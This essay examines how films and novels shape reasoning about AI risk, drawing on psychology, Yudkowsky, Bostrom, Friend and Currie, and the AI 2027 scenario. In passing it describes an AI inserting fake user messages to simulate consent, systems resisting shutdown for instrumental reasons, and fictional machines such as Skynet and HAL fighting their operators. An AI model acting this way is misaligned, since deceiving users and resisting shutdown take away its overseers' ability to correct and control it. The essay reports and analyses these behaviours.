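# How beliefs taken from fiction affect expert and public reasoning about AI risk

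## What it would mean for fiction to distort beliefs about AI

Many people met killer robots and rogue computers in films and novels long before they heard an argument about AI risk. AI risk is the possible harm from AI systems, which ranges from surveillance and job loss today to a catastrophe caused by misuse or loss of control. Some commentators think films have made the public fear AI too much, while others think films have made real warnings sound silly. A fiction-derived belief is a belief about the real world that a person holds, or holds more strongly, because of a story presented as invented. Fiction distorts a person's judgment only when it shifts that judgment in a way the evidence does not warrant.

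Suppose someone hears that advanced AI could be dangerous and asks, "Like *Terminator*?" In the 1984 film *The Terminator* and its sequels, a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots after the survivors. The question could come from at least four different states of mind.

A person may learn a false fact from fiction. For example, she may think that an AI system could start a nuclear war tomorrow, as Skynet does. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites RAND Corporation researchers who concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in command and control systems. They added that this could change if militaries build AI models into the decision chain or if the models gain unauthorised access. Her belief is therefore wrong as things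 stand, and she could find that out by looking it up.

Fiction may also shape how someone imagines AI risk without giving her any false beliefs. She may know that a screenwriter invented Skynet and still picture it when she thinks of dangerous AI. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the Chicago Sun-Times columnist Neil Steinberg put his title question to Gemini, Google's chatbot. It answered that the usual worries bear little resemblance to *The Terminator* or to a surprise nuclear attack. Steinberg replied that this was the scenario that had first come to his mind. His column is humorous, but the experience is probably common.

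A third possibility is that the film left her with a feeling. She is uneasy about intelligent machines in general, and this affects how she reacts to any news about them, even though the unease isn't tied to a particular claim. In the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), the columnist Steven Greenhut admits that people "steeped in dystopian movies" easily start thinking about a bunker when they read the latest warnings. The feeling can also be positive, and someone who grew up fond of a loyal film robot may trust a chatbot more than she should.

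Finally, she may only be using a shorthand. "Like *Terminator*?" is a quick way to ask whether the danger is machines turning on people, and she would believe the same things if the film had never been made. Greenhut uses the film this way when he likens a think tank's report on misbehaving AI agents to the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. His knowledge of the agents comes from the report, and he uses the film only to give readers a sense of what it describes. The number of times people mention *The Terminator* is therefore a very poor measure of how much the film has affected their beliefs.

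### Source monitoring, availability and transportation

Psychologists have a separate idea for each way in which a story could do more than supply a shorthand.

Source monitoring is the mental process of working out where a remembered piece of information came from, as when a person wonders whether she took her medicine or only thought about taking it. Johnson and Mitchell, who give that example in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, explain that a memory typically has no label recording its origin. People infer the origin from the memory's content, such as how much they can see and hear in it and whether they recall a time and place. They mostly do this quickly and without noticing, but they take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. The inference can fail. An early full statement of the theory, also titled *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay,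 1993), discussed the "incorporation of fiction into fact" among related phenomena. This could happen with memories about AI. A half-remembered shot of a drone picking its own target might come from a news report or a thriller, and either would leave much the same picture. Psychologists have tested mix-ups of this kind in memory experiments.

Remembering the source is only a partial defence, though. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, point out that a single source can mix true and invented content. A viewer may know that she got an idea from a film but not know whether the writers made it up. Gander and colleagues also hold that fiction can alter beliefs and attitudes even when it is obviously fictional, citing the example of a reader who takes from a novel the idea that mental illness is contagious.

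Availability means judging something more likely because examples of it come to mind easily. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), the paper that introduced the idea, gives the example of a driver who passes an overturned car and feels for a while that an accident is more probable, although one wreck barely changes the odds. The habit serves people reasonably well, since common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads them when something is memorable for reasons other than frequency, such as being shown in a vivid film. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that an accidental nuclear war had seemed more likely to many readers after they saw a film that portrayed one, but did not test this.

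Transportation is absorption in a story, as when a passenger reading a novel rides past her stop. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined it as absorption that involves imagery, feeling and attention together, and built a questionnaire to measure it. This matters here because an absorbed person may be less resistant to what the story implies. Green and Appel (2024) describe people as entering the world of a narrative and leaving it changed, at least temporarily.

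Failed source monitoring is the natural explanation when someone holds a false factual belief, availability when the same scenario always comes to mind first, and transportation when an attitude changes. But more than one mechanism can contribute to the same effect. An absorbing film is also easy to remember, and a viewer who forgets where an image came from may find it more convincing as a result.

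### Too much fear, too little, or fear of the wrong thing

People can be right or wrong about many different AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The systemic risks are mainly to jobs and to people's ability to think and choose for themselves. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes criminal misuse, damage to information and threats to critical systems as already more pronounced than other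 risks, both in what models can do and in actual incidents.

Relative to that range, a story could distort someone's judgment in three ways. The obvious one is overestimation, where she thinks a harm is more likely, or will come sooner, than the evidence supports.

Fiction can also distort beliefs by leading someone to reject a warning because it sounds like a film. This is called absurdity bias, the habit of dismissing a claim because it sounds strange or like science fiction, without weighing the reasons for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told the Associated Press that the arguments for AI doomsday are "sci-fi" and unsound. That remark alone doesn't show that he is biased, since he may have weighed the arguments, found them poor, and then called them "sci-fi". It would be distortion if he had dismissed them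 for sounding like science fiction without weighing them.

Availability can produce dismissal as well as fear. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who can think of no reasonable scenario that leads to an event deem it impossible or highly unlikely. This is a problem for anyone trying to explain AI catastrophe. ABC News reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety in 2026, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." A listener whose only scenario comes from *The Terminator*, and who finds the film ridiculous, has no reasonable scenario to think of and may dismiss the risk.

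Finally, fiction can direct attention to the wrong scenario. Tversky and Kahneman argued that a compelling story about how something will happen can make it harder to imagine other stories about it, especially ones with a different ending. Many AI researchers worry less about machines that suddenly decide to end humanity than about people, groups or states that use AI against their enemies, and most of those who do fear the machines don't expect them to be malicious. A viewer watching for a hateful robot could miss both concerns, as well as financial scams that use AI.

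Attention to the wrong scenario is the hardest of these errors to detect, because it need not change how worried people are. In a hypothetical case, the evidence supports a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, with 6 points from human misuse, 3 from systems that pursue a wrong goal without malice, and 1 from machines that turn hostile. If a woman thinking only of hostile machines answers "10 percent", a pollster who asked only for the total would count her as well informed. She might still vote for a ban on armed robots and ignore the security of laboratories.

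### Influence and error

Calling a belief distorted presupposes some standard of what people ought to believe. Showing that a film changed someone's mind is not enough to show that it misled them, because fiction also teaches people things that are true. *Taking the unreal seriously* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) mentions both the worry that American jurors get their picture of the justice system from television dramas such as *Law and Order* and the fact that people learn real facts from historical novels. The same mental process may be at work in both cases, even though the novel reader ends up better informed.

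The benchmark is easy to find for checkable facts, such as whether an AI system can currently launch a missile. It is harder to find for the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, because nobody can count past cases and informed people disagree widely. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that the true probability of a unique event is unknowable, but they thought that studying how a person reached a judgment could still suggest whether it was too high or too low. This seems right, but it supports only modest conclusions. It is circular to assume that the risk is tiny and then cite the public's higher estimate as proof that films have misled people.

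People often argue from where a belief came from instead of checking it against a benchmark. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the chains of reasoning in people's opinions about AI risk, records two speakers arguing that a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step, so the public's fear is cultural conditioning rather than a rational assessment of the risk. The premise may well be true, and the conclusion may describe how many people came by their fear, but neither settles how large the risk is. Plenty of people first heard of asteroid impacts from a disaster film, and asteroids do hit the Earth. The same caution applies to the view in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that tales of AI seeking survival and resources reveal more about people than about language models. That view could be an excellent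 explanation of why people tell these tales, but finding out how language models behave requires studying the models themselves.

The reverse argument, that a film was right because something like it later happened, is no better. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026), a report by David Pogue, calls loss of control to computers one of the oldest plots in science fiction and says it stopped being fiction in the summer of 2026. Greenhut cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 1,664 real-world "loss of control incidents" in 2026. In one of them, an AI system inserted fake user messages into its own conversation to simulate consent. That is far from Skynet, and well short of a permanent loss of control. Still, the incidents give someone who decided in 1984 that computers might slip out of their operators' control more support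 for that belief than she had then, although the film itself has never provided any.

Her case also shows that the same belief can go beyond the evidence in one decade and match it in another, so any charge of distortion has to specify a date. Someone can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. If a film raises a viewer's estimate to exactly the level the evidence supports, it has not distorted her estimate. But her estimate isn't based on the evidence, so it will probably stay the same when the evidence changes.

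### What could show distortion

The most direct test is a randomised experiment. A researcher randomly assigns volunteers to watch either a film about a hostile AI or one on an unrelated subject, then asks everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the films. Such a difference shows that the films influenced beliefs, but to show distortion the researcher must also argue that nothing in the film about AI should have changed anyone's mind. That is usually easy to argue, since a screenwriter's decision that Skynet attacks is no evidence about real systems. But a character might raise a genuine consideration that a viewer had never thought of, and then some change of mind would be reasonable.

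Surveying people in the cinema lobby may capture only a passing mood, so researchers also need to test beliefs days or weeks later. These later tests can show whether people still know where they got an idea. Gander and colleagues propose an experiment in which participants learn new information, some true and some invented, from several sources. The researchers would then test separately whether participants remember the source and whether they remember if the information was fictional. Someone who has forgotten both and asserts an invented claim as fact would be a fairly clear case of distortion.

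Researchers can also compare what people believe with the reasons they can give. One person might fear that AI could help novices build biological weapons, and mention that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out this risk. Her reason doesn't depend on fiction. Another person might only be able to describe scenes from films or novels. This comparison is informative but imperfect. People make up reasons after the fact, and someone who forgets where a memory came from may sincerely name the wrong source. Some people also hold a sound belief because they trust an expert whose reasoning they couldn't repeat.

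A correlation between watching science fiction and fearing AI cannot show that fiction distorts beliefs. The films may have frightened people, or anxious people may choose frightening films. People keen on technology may also watch more science fiction and read more news about AI, and the news may be the source of their worry. Even if the films did cause the fear, it might be in proportion to the risk.

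A lack of correlation between watching films and beliefs about AI wouldn't show that the films have no effect, either. A story as famous as *The Terminator* reaches people who have never watched it, through jokes, headlines and conversation, so almost everyone in a survey may have been exposed to it. Averages can also hide effects, in both surveys and experiments. If the same film makes some viewers too frightened and leads others to dismiss warnings, the average may not change.

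## The argument that stories mislead reasoning about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that more than half the time when he raised the subject, people asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He would answer that he tried to avoid generalising from fictional evidence, that is, drawing conclusions from events in a story as if they had really happened. He explained why in a blog essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007).

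Yudkowsky accepts that nobody in these conversations thinks the films are true. He also raises the natural objection that science fiction authors have already tried to picture the future, so we might as well use their work.

### What makes a good story

Part of his answer is that even the most diligent science fiction writers are storytellers first, and a good story must meet different requirements from a good forecast. He builds here on two earlier writers.

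The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002), his survey of the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. The bias is a tendency to overrate scenarios that make good stories and overlook those that do not. Bostrom asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. This may be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes repel, he wrote, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Audiences therefore rarely see it, and it comes to seem far-fetched. He suggested giving more credence to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones.

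Bostrom thought that correcting for the influence of films might raise, rather than lower, the total probability assigned to an existential catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives when the heroes beat the robots, so anyone who shifts probability from that plot to sudden extinction becomes more pessimistic. But he offered all this as a supposition about where people's intuitions come from, and he called the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. Many researchers believed that the public overestimates heavily publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, while one study he cited found the data consistent with people estimating risks rationally, apart from a slight bias. He also warned against applying findings about personal risks to the extinction of the species.

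Yudkowsky's other source is a 2006 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson that lists biases of science fiction. Hanson took the list from an article on nanotechnology in novels by the physicist and science fiction author John Cramer, published in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990). Cramer wrote that a technology with too much power spoils the suspense, and that the future has to resemble the present enough for readers to follow. He also wrote that novels concentrate on a few characters, whereas thousands of people drive a real technological revolution, and that no character can be much more intelligent than the author. That last limit matters a great deal for stories about AI, because a novelist can't write out the plans of a machine that thinks of things no novelist would.

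Several of the books that Cramer reviewed for the Foresight Institute avoid these problems. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, expected accelerating technology to culminate within decades in an upheaval he called the Singularity. In his *Marooned in Realtime*, the characters are in suspended animation when it happens, and they wake to a murder mystery on a depopulated Earth. Leo Frankowski's *Copernick's Rebellion* gives a world-changing biotechnology to two clever and lucky men. In Jeffrey Carver's *From a Changeling Star*, one faction keeps nanotechnology secret, so civilisation as a whole carries on much as before. Cramer enjoyed some of these books but found little in them to help anyone prepare.

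He was also unimpressed by the genre's record of predictions. Stories set after a global nuclear war were hugely popular, but no such war had happened, and he knew of no story that had accurately predicted AIDS or the fall of the Iron Curtain. This test is slightly unfair, because his list of misses includes a supernova, which nobody else predicted either. A proper comparison would compare novelists with other forecasters on the same questions.

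Hanson's *Biases Of Fiction* describes how stories in general differ from real life. Characters have simpler and clearer motives than real people and are more likely to fight for what they want. Open conflict is more common, and outcomes depend more on motives and plans and less on chance or large social forces. In stories about AI, these tendencies favour a villain. Suppose that a thousand companies each hand slightly too many decisions to software that nobody fully understands, and the combined result is a disaster. Because this disaster involves no malice and hardly any confrontation, a screenwriter would probably add both.

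### One path through the future

Yudkowsky thinks correcting for these slants would not be enough, because an author has to choose one outcome and supply the details, while a forecaster can spread her probability over many. He writes that the author can't say "I don't know", even though characters can be ignorant. He illustrates this with a parody in which an astronaut boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent.

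Choosing the plot at random wouldn't solve the problem. One reader of the essay had tried writing a story by the rules of a role-playing game, and a reply in the comments explained why this still falls short of analysis. Suppose the stock market has a 60 percent chance of rising and a 40 percent chance of falling. Someone who rolls a ten-sided die, gets a seven and announces that the market will fall has left out the probabilities, which were the most useful thing she knew.

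The details cause trouble of their own, because each one makes the whole story less likely. As an illustration, take a film with five main developments:

- An army puts an AI system in charge of its weapons.
- The system turns against people.
- It starts a nuclear war.
- It builds robots to hunt the survivors.
- The survivors organise a resistance.

Even if each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance of happening, which is very generous, and none affected the likelihood of the others, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Yet a viewer who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the whole film is plausible. The name makes this worse, because people talk about "a *Terminator* scenario" as if it were a single event.

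This result assumes that the five developments are independent. If they tended to occur together, their joint probability would be higher, though it could never exceed 70 percent. The calculation is also an argument only against the film's exact plot. The broader claim that an AI system causes a catastrophe covers this plot and many others, so it must be at least as likely. Showing that humanoid robots would be an impractical way to hunt survivors therefore tells us very little about whether AI is dangerous.

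### Ninety-eight bits out of a hundred

Yudkowsky thinks that most of the damage occurs when a particular scenario first comes up for discussion. He explains this with bits, the units in which mathematicians measure information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the remaining possibilities in half. In the game of twenty questions, the answers to twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one object from about a million. The answers to a hundred can pick out one from more than a million trillion trillion.

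In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep humans in capsules and feed them a simulated world. Yudkowsky treats the idea that AI will do this to people as a 100-bit proposition, meaning one so specific that a person would need about 100 bits of evidence to single it out from the alternatives. Ninety-eight bits would narrow the possibilities to four, and two more would identify one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the few possibilities that deserve serious attention. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped that step and taken the possibility from screenwriters, who chose it for reasons other than evidence.

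The figures are only illustrative, and they apply best to a questioner who takes the film literally. Many people who mention *The Matrix* probably mean something like "could machines end up controlling us?", which is far less specific and needs far less evidence to be worth considering. A commenter on the essay defended such references as "lossy compression", since naming a film is much quicker than explaining the idea in full, but admitted to having underestimated how much noise they add. The noise is unlikely to be random, because listeners tend to remember the capsules, which are vivid and have the least evidence behind them.

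The film then shapes the rest of the conversation. Yudkowsky argues that *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies and a long war, so people ask who will win and who ought to. They don't ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, how much depends on how developers build the first ones, or whether anyone could predict the behaviour of something smarter than humans. Journalists used to ask him whether the future would be like *2001*, in which a spaceship's computer kills the crew, or like *A.I.*, in which a robot boy wants his adoptive mother to love him.

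Yudkowsky's list of neglected questions reflects his own view of AI. Instead of robot armies, he describes a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, that uses nanotechnology to win at once. The essay contains no evidence for this picture. A labour economist would list quite different questions, but she could make the same complaint about spending the first half of every interview on robot armies.

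### A film as a precedent

Yudkowsky argues that a story can mislead people who know it is invented. He says that fans of *The Terminator* treat the film as a historical case, though they did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, when Skynet attacks in the series. When he suggests that someone might build a very smart AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if asking about a real war on another planet. They don't believe the film, but it is what psychologists call "available", meaning that it comes to mind easily.

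Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence as well. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a technologically advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime* who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

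Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows exactly what the error is. A person multiplies the odds she gives a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a woman puts the chance of a robot uprising this century at 1 percent, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then learns that a studio has released a film about one. Studios make such films because people buy tickets, so suppose the film had a 90 percent chance of existing whether or not an uprising is coming. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, so her estimate should stay at 1 percent.

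The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the risk. If studios would have made a ridiculous film about a robot uprising whether or not an uprising was likely, the film is no evidence that one won't happen. The shortage of films about quiet extinction is also no evidence that quiet extinction won't happen.

Yudkowsky's position is stricter than Bostrom's, and summaries can blur the difference. One summary, reposted by the LessWrong forum user MinibearRex (2011), describes fiction as a data set that doesn't represent the real world. Pollsters can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and Bostrom's advice to favour boring scenarios is roughly a correction of this kind. Yudkowsky thinks fiction provides no sample to correct. His example is the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*. He writes that a viewer who sees three of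 them and then expects anyone with a brain implant to be heartless has formed a stereotype "based on literally zero evidence".

### When an author's forecast counts

The likelihood ratio is 1 only if the author was equally likely to write the story whether or not a robot uprising was coming. That assumption can fail when the author knows the subject and has tried to get it right. If a well-informed novelist were twice as likely to write about an uprising when one was coming as when one wasn't, the woman's odds would rise from 1:99 to 2:99, and her estimate from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

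Yudkowsky accepts that he could properly have pointed out Vinge's decision to write Tunç as crippled, which may or may not have reflected Vinge's honest forecast, and then given that decision whatever weight it deserved. That weight is hard to determine. Tunç may be weak because Vinge expected brain implants to disappoint, or because an all-powerful character would have ruined a murder mystery. Vinge also discussed his expectation of a Singularity directly in his story collection *True Names*. Readers can weigh that discussion as they would any other informed person's opinion, without guessing which parts of a plot he meant seriously.

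According to the magazine Locus, science fiction writers repeatedly explain that they are exploring possible futures and never really try to predict. It quotes Harlan Ellison, who in 1982 mocked newspaper editors for supposing that his stories of a bizarre future America gave him "Delphic insights". In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, a science fiction writer concedes that practice does not make anyone perfect at prediction, though it may help to outline the problem.

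Science fiction's famous successes are weaker evidence of the genre's reliability than they seem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay credits Jules Verne with predicting the travel time to the Moon fairly accurately, Arthur C. Clarke with predicting the geostationary satellite, and John Brunner with predicting the computer worm. The commenter says people remember these predictions and forget the stories in which space pirates had robot servants but navigated by slide rule. A reader deciding how far to trust the genre would have to count the failed predictions as well.

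### People who read no science fiction

Another commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he still considered science fiction good training for thinking about the future. Someone replied that people who read none of it often seem extremely prone to absurdity bias. According to the reply, they imagine the future as the present plus jetpacks and silver jumpsuits, and they assume this is the only version because they haven't read a hundred others. The person who replied thought that people who don't read science fiction often invent bad science fiction of their own instead.

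*Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, suggests why this might happen. People may judge an event less probable the less it resembles what they consider typical, and his examples include "machines thinking" and eggs that unscramble themselves. Someone who has read many novels about thinking machines may find the idea less outlandish and so be more willing to consider the reasons for it.

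The commenter's reply seriously challenges Yudkowsky's sweeping claim that any influence that isn't evidence makes judgment worse on average. The claim is reasonable for people whose estimates are sound to begin with. But if someone starts out rejecting everything unfamiliar, a story that makes her more open to strange ideas could well improve her judgment, even though it contains no information about AI. Still, the commenter offers no data, and people who are already open to strange ideas may just be more likely to read science fiction. The reply also defends reading a hundred stories, whereas the essay criticizes people who have one film in mind. Yudkowsky still uses stories himself, including in the 2025 book on AI risk he wrote with Nate Soares.

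### The psychological claims

Bayes' rule doesn't determine how often people commit the fallacy or how much harm it does. A critic in the comments complained that Yudkowsky estimates neither. Yudkowsky's "more than half the time" comes from his own conversations and counts people who mentioned a film, some of whom were surely using it as shorthand. He also suggests that films are hard to disbelieve because whatever our distant ancestors saw was true. That is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

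His main experimental evidence is priming, in which exposure to one thing makes related thoughts come to mind more easily. He asks how much havoc a two-hour film could cause if a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates. Priming research looked much stronger in 2007 than it does now. The most basic finding, that people recognise a word such as "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", has held up well, but many of the more dramatic findings, in which words or images changed how people behaved, have not.

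In a well-known 1996 experiment by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues, in *Behavioral Priming* (2012), repeated the experiment using infrared sensors to time the walkers, and found slowing only when they had led the experimenters to expect it. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects in 36 groups of participants. They did not replicate either of two earlier findings, that pictures of the American flag made people more conservative and that pictures of money made them more favourable to the existing social system. Anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered, replicated strongly.

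Anchoring experiments support the idea that irrelevant information can shift a numerical estimate, but a film about a robot war rarely gives the viewer a number, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Yudkowsky's inference from the effect of a glimpsed word to the effect of a whole film is weaker still, because the word may have little or no effect. The failed replications don't show that films are harmless, because a film lasts far longer than a glimpse of a word and can absorb a viewer completely. Measuring a film's effect requires experiments with actual stories.

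## The argument that fiction helps people think about AI risk

Some people who take AI catastrophe seriously think it is a mistake to disown films like *Terminator*. In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked whether the danger it describes is "for real". His guest, the journalist Kelsey Piper, replied that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and that ridiculous stories about robots that deeply loathe humanity had damaged work on the problem. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, who claims no expertise in AI, would have answered yes.

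The defence summarises the worry in two steps. People may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. According to skluug, these possibilities make the danger both worth taking seriously and an obvious plot for a film. Someone who asks about *The Terminator* has therefore already understood the main point. If an expert tells her that the real concern is nothing like the film, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, she will wonder whether she has misunderstood or the expert is hiding something.

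In the post, skluug also accuses advocates of motivated reasoning, saying they deny the resemblance because they know people find the film silly and don't want AI risk to sound silly. In skluug's view this isn't deliberate deceit, but a speaker should care first about whether a statement is true. Denying the resemblance is also unlikely to work, because much of what people find silly in the film is the idea of an AI exterminating humanity.

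### Why Skynet attacks

A common objection is that machines in films hate people, whereas researchers worry about instrumental behaviour, meaning actions a system takes to help it reach some other goal. A system built to cure a disease might stop its operators from switching it off because it can't cure anything once it is off. Many goals would give a system the same reason to protect itself, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. In a 2018 interview, the writer Sam Harris dismissed armies of malicious robots as a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible on his side expected computers to develop a spontaneous desire to harm people.

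Skynet doesn't hate anyone, as skluug points out. In the first *Terminator* film, a character explains that it "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. HAL, the computer in *2001*, turns on the crew after they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would jeopardise the mission. Other fictional machines do hate people. One in *The Matrix* calls humanity a plague, and skluug suspects that critics have confused that film with *The Terminator*.

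The film's dialogue supports skluug here, but the post's own examples suggest that viewers may remember the film differently. Piper and Harris had both thought about AI risk far more than most filmgoers, and both associated the film with malice. If they missed Skynet's motive, the film probably hasn't taught many other people about instrumental behaviour.

In the post, skluug concedes some differences between *The Terminator* and AI risk. The film's time travel is absurd, but people who ask about the film are not asking about that. Its war is also a roughly fair fight, while many researchers expect that a superintelligent machine would win easily. If they are right, skluug writes, the real danger is "worse than Terminator".

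AI might also cause a disaster that looks quite different from The Terminator, as Dylan Matthews argued in a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He drew on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the second, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano later explained that he had meant influence more broadly, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether the misreading had led to the article's theme or resulted from it. If it resulted from the theme, Matthews misdescribed the risk because he was trying to distance it from the film.

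### What readers take from a story

Philosophers have long disputed whether fiction teaches people anything about the world. Stacie Friend, of the University of Edinburgh, thinks it does, in large part by teaching them ordinary facts. In *Fiction, Belief and Understanding* (Friend, 2023), she proposes that readers assume a story's world is like the real one except where the work indicates otherwise. They use what they already know to follow the plot, and they take new information from the story on subjects where they think the author is accurate.

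One of her examples is Min Jin Lee's novel *Pachinko*. In a scene set in Osaka in 1933, strangers smile politely at a Korean man called Yoseb until they hear his accent. Readers may well learn from this scene that many Japanese people held negative stereotypes about Koreans, though no competent reader concludes that Yoseb existed.

Under Friend's defence, a reader is justified in believing what she takes from a novel only if she has good grounds for treating it as accurate on that subject and no reason to distrust the author. Friend thinks a rational reader who knows that Michael Crichton is unreliable on climate change shouldn't believe what his novel *State of Fear* implies about climate scientists. She also considers the idea that fiction teaches by simplifying, as the ideal gas law does when it ignores interactions between molecules. She replies that scientists know when the gas law is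 accurate enough to use, and that it is hard to know the same about fiction.

That condition is hard to meet for stories about advanced AI. Readers of *Pachinko* can draw on some knowledge of prejudice, and Lee could research the period. Nobody has encountered a superintelligent machine, so a novelist has few facts to work from, and readers have little basis for deciding which parts to believe.

Gregory Currie, a philosopher at the University of York, is more sceptical. He accepts that fiction can provide reasonable beliefs and sometimes knowledge. But in *Book Symposium*, where he introduces his 2020 book *Imagining and Knowing*, he writes that people who make ambitious claims for fiction "owe us better arguments, and better evidence". Lamarque's review of the book quotes one of his worries, that novels offer an "easily won certainty" about what characters are thinking. Readers may then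 become overconfident about understanding real people. Fiction could make people overconfident about understanding machines in the same way. A screenwriter can state Skynet's goals in one line of dialogue, but researchers have to infer a real system's goals from its behaviour and from what they can understand of its internal workings.

Lamarque, who is sympathetic to Currie's caution, notes that Currie's book separates imagining from believing so sharply at the outset that learning from fiction looks doubtful before any evidence is considered. Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, objects that Currie underrates imagination, which scientists need for their boldest discoveries. This is a good point about where hypotheses come from, and a novelist could think of one, but scientists would still have to find out whether it is true.

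### Thought experiments and evidence

In *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024), Friend, Currie and four co-authors discuss whether stories can serve as thought experiments, in which someone imagines a scenario instead of observing one. A thought experiment can show what follows from a set of assumptions, or reveal a case that a general rule doesn't account for. It differs from evidence, which depends on what actually happens, because an author can make an imaginary event turn out however she likes.

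The 1964 film *Fail Safe* shows how a story can be informative. In it, the United States accidentally launches a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union despite the controls at US bomber command. Currie and colleagues point out that people who wait to see how a plan fails cannot prevent the failure, so it makes sense to imagine failures in advance. If the film had represented the controls fairly, viewers might have had grounds to think nuclear war more likely than they had before, but it is widely accepted that the film misdescribed the controls. Viewers could only find out whether the film was accurate by checking how the real controls worked.

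Currie's main objection to treating novels and films as thought experiments is that they are too elaborate. A good thought experiment poses one precise problem and leaves out subplots. Novelists add vivid characters, surprises and emotion, which make it harder to judge whether the central events are plausible. By this standard, *Terminator 2* is a poor thought experiment, but a two-sentence summary of its premise, in which a military computer resists its operators when they try to switch it off, is a decent one.

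### AI 2027

Some people who worry about AI now write fiction designed to avoid the faults of films. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

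The authors say their goal is "predictive accuracy". Unlike a screenwriter, they wrote the first period and then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after that, and that the changes they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and his colleagues credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

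A story still has to put events on particular dates. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median estimate for an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI progress, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. They kept the original date because 2027 was still his single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, so Alexander suggests thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the possibilities.

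The difference between the most likely year and the median is easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027 and a 15 percent chance for each of 2028 and 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the event won't happen in 2027. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note about this difference to its website "to prevent misunderstandings", so it evidently thought readers could take the date too literally.

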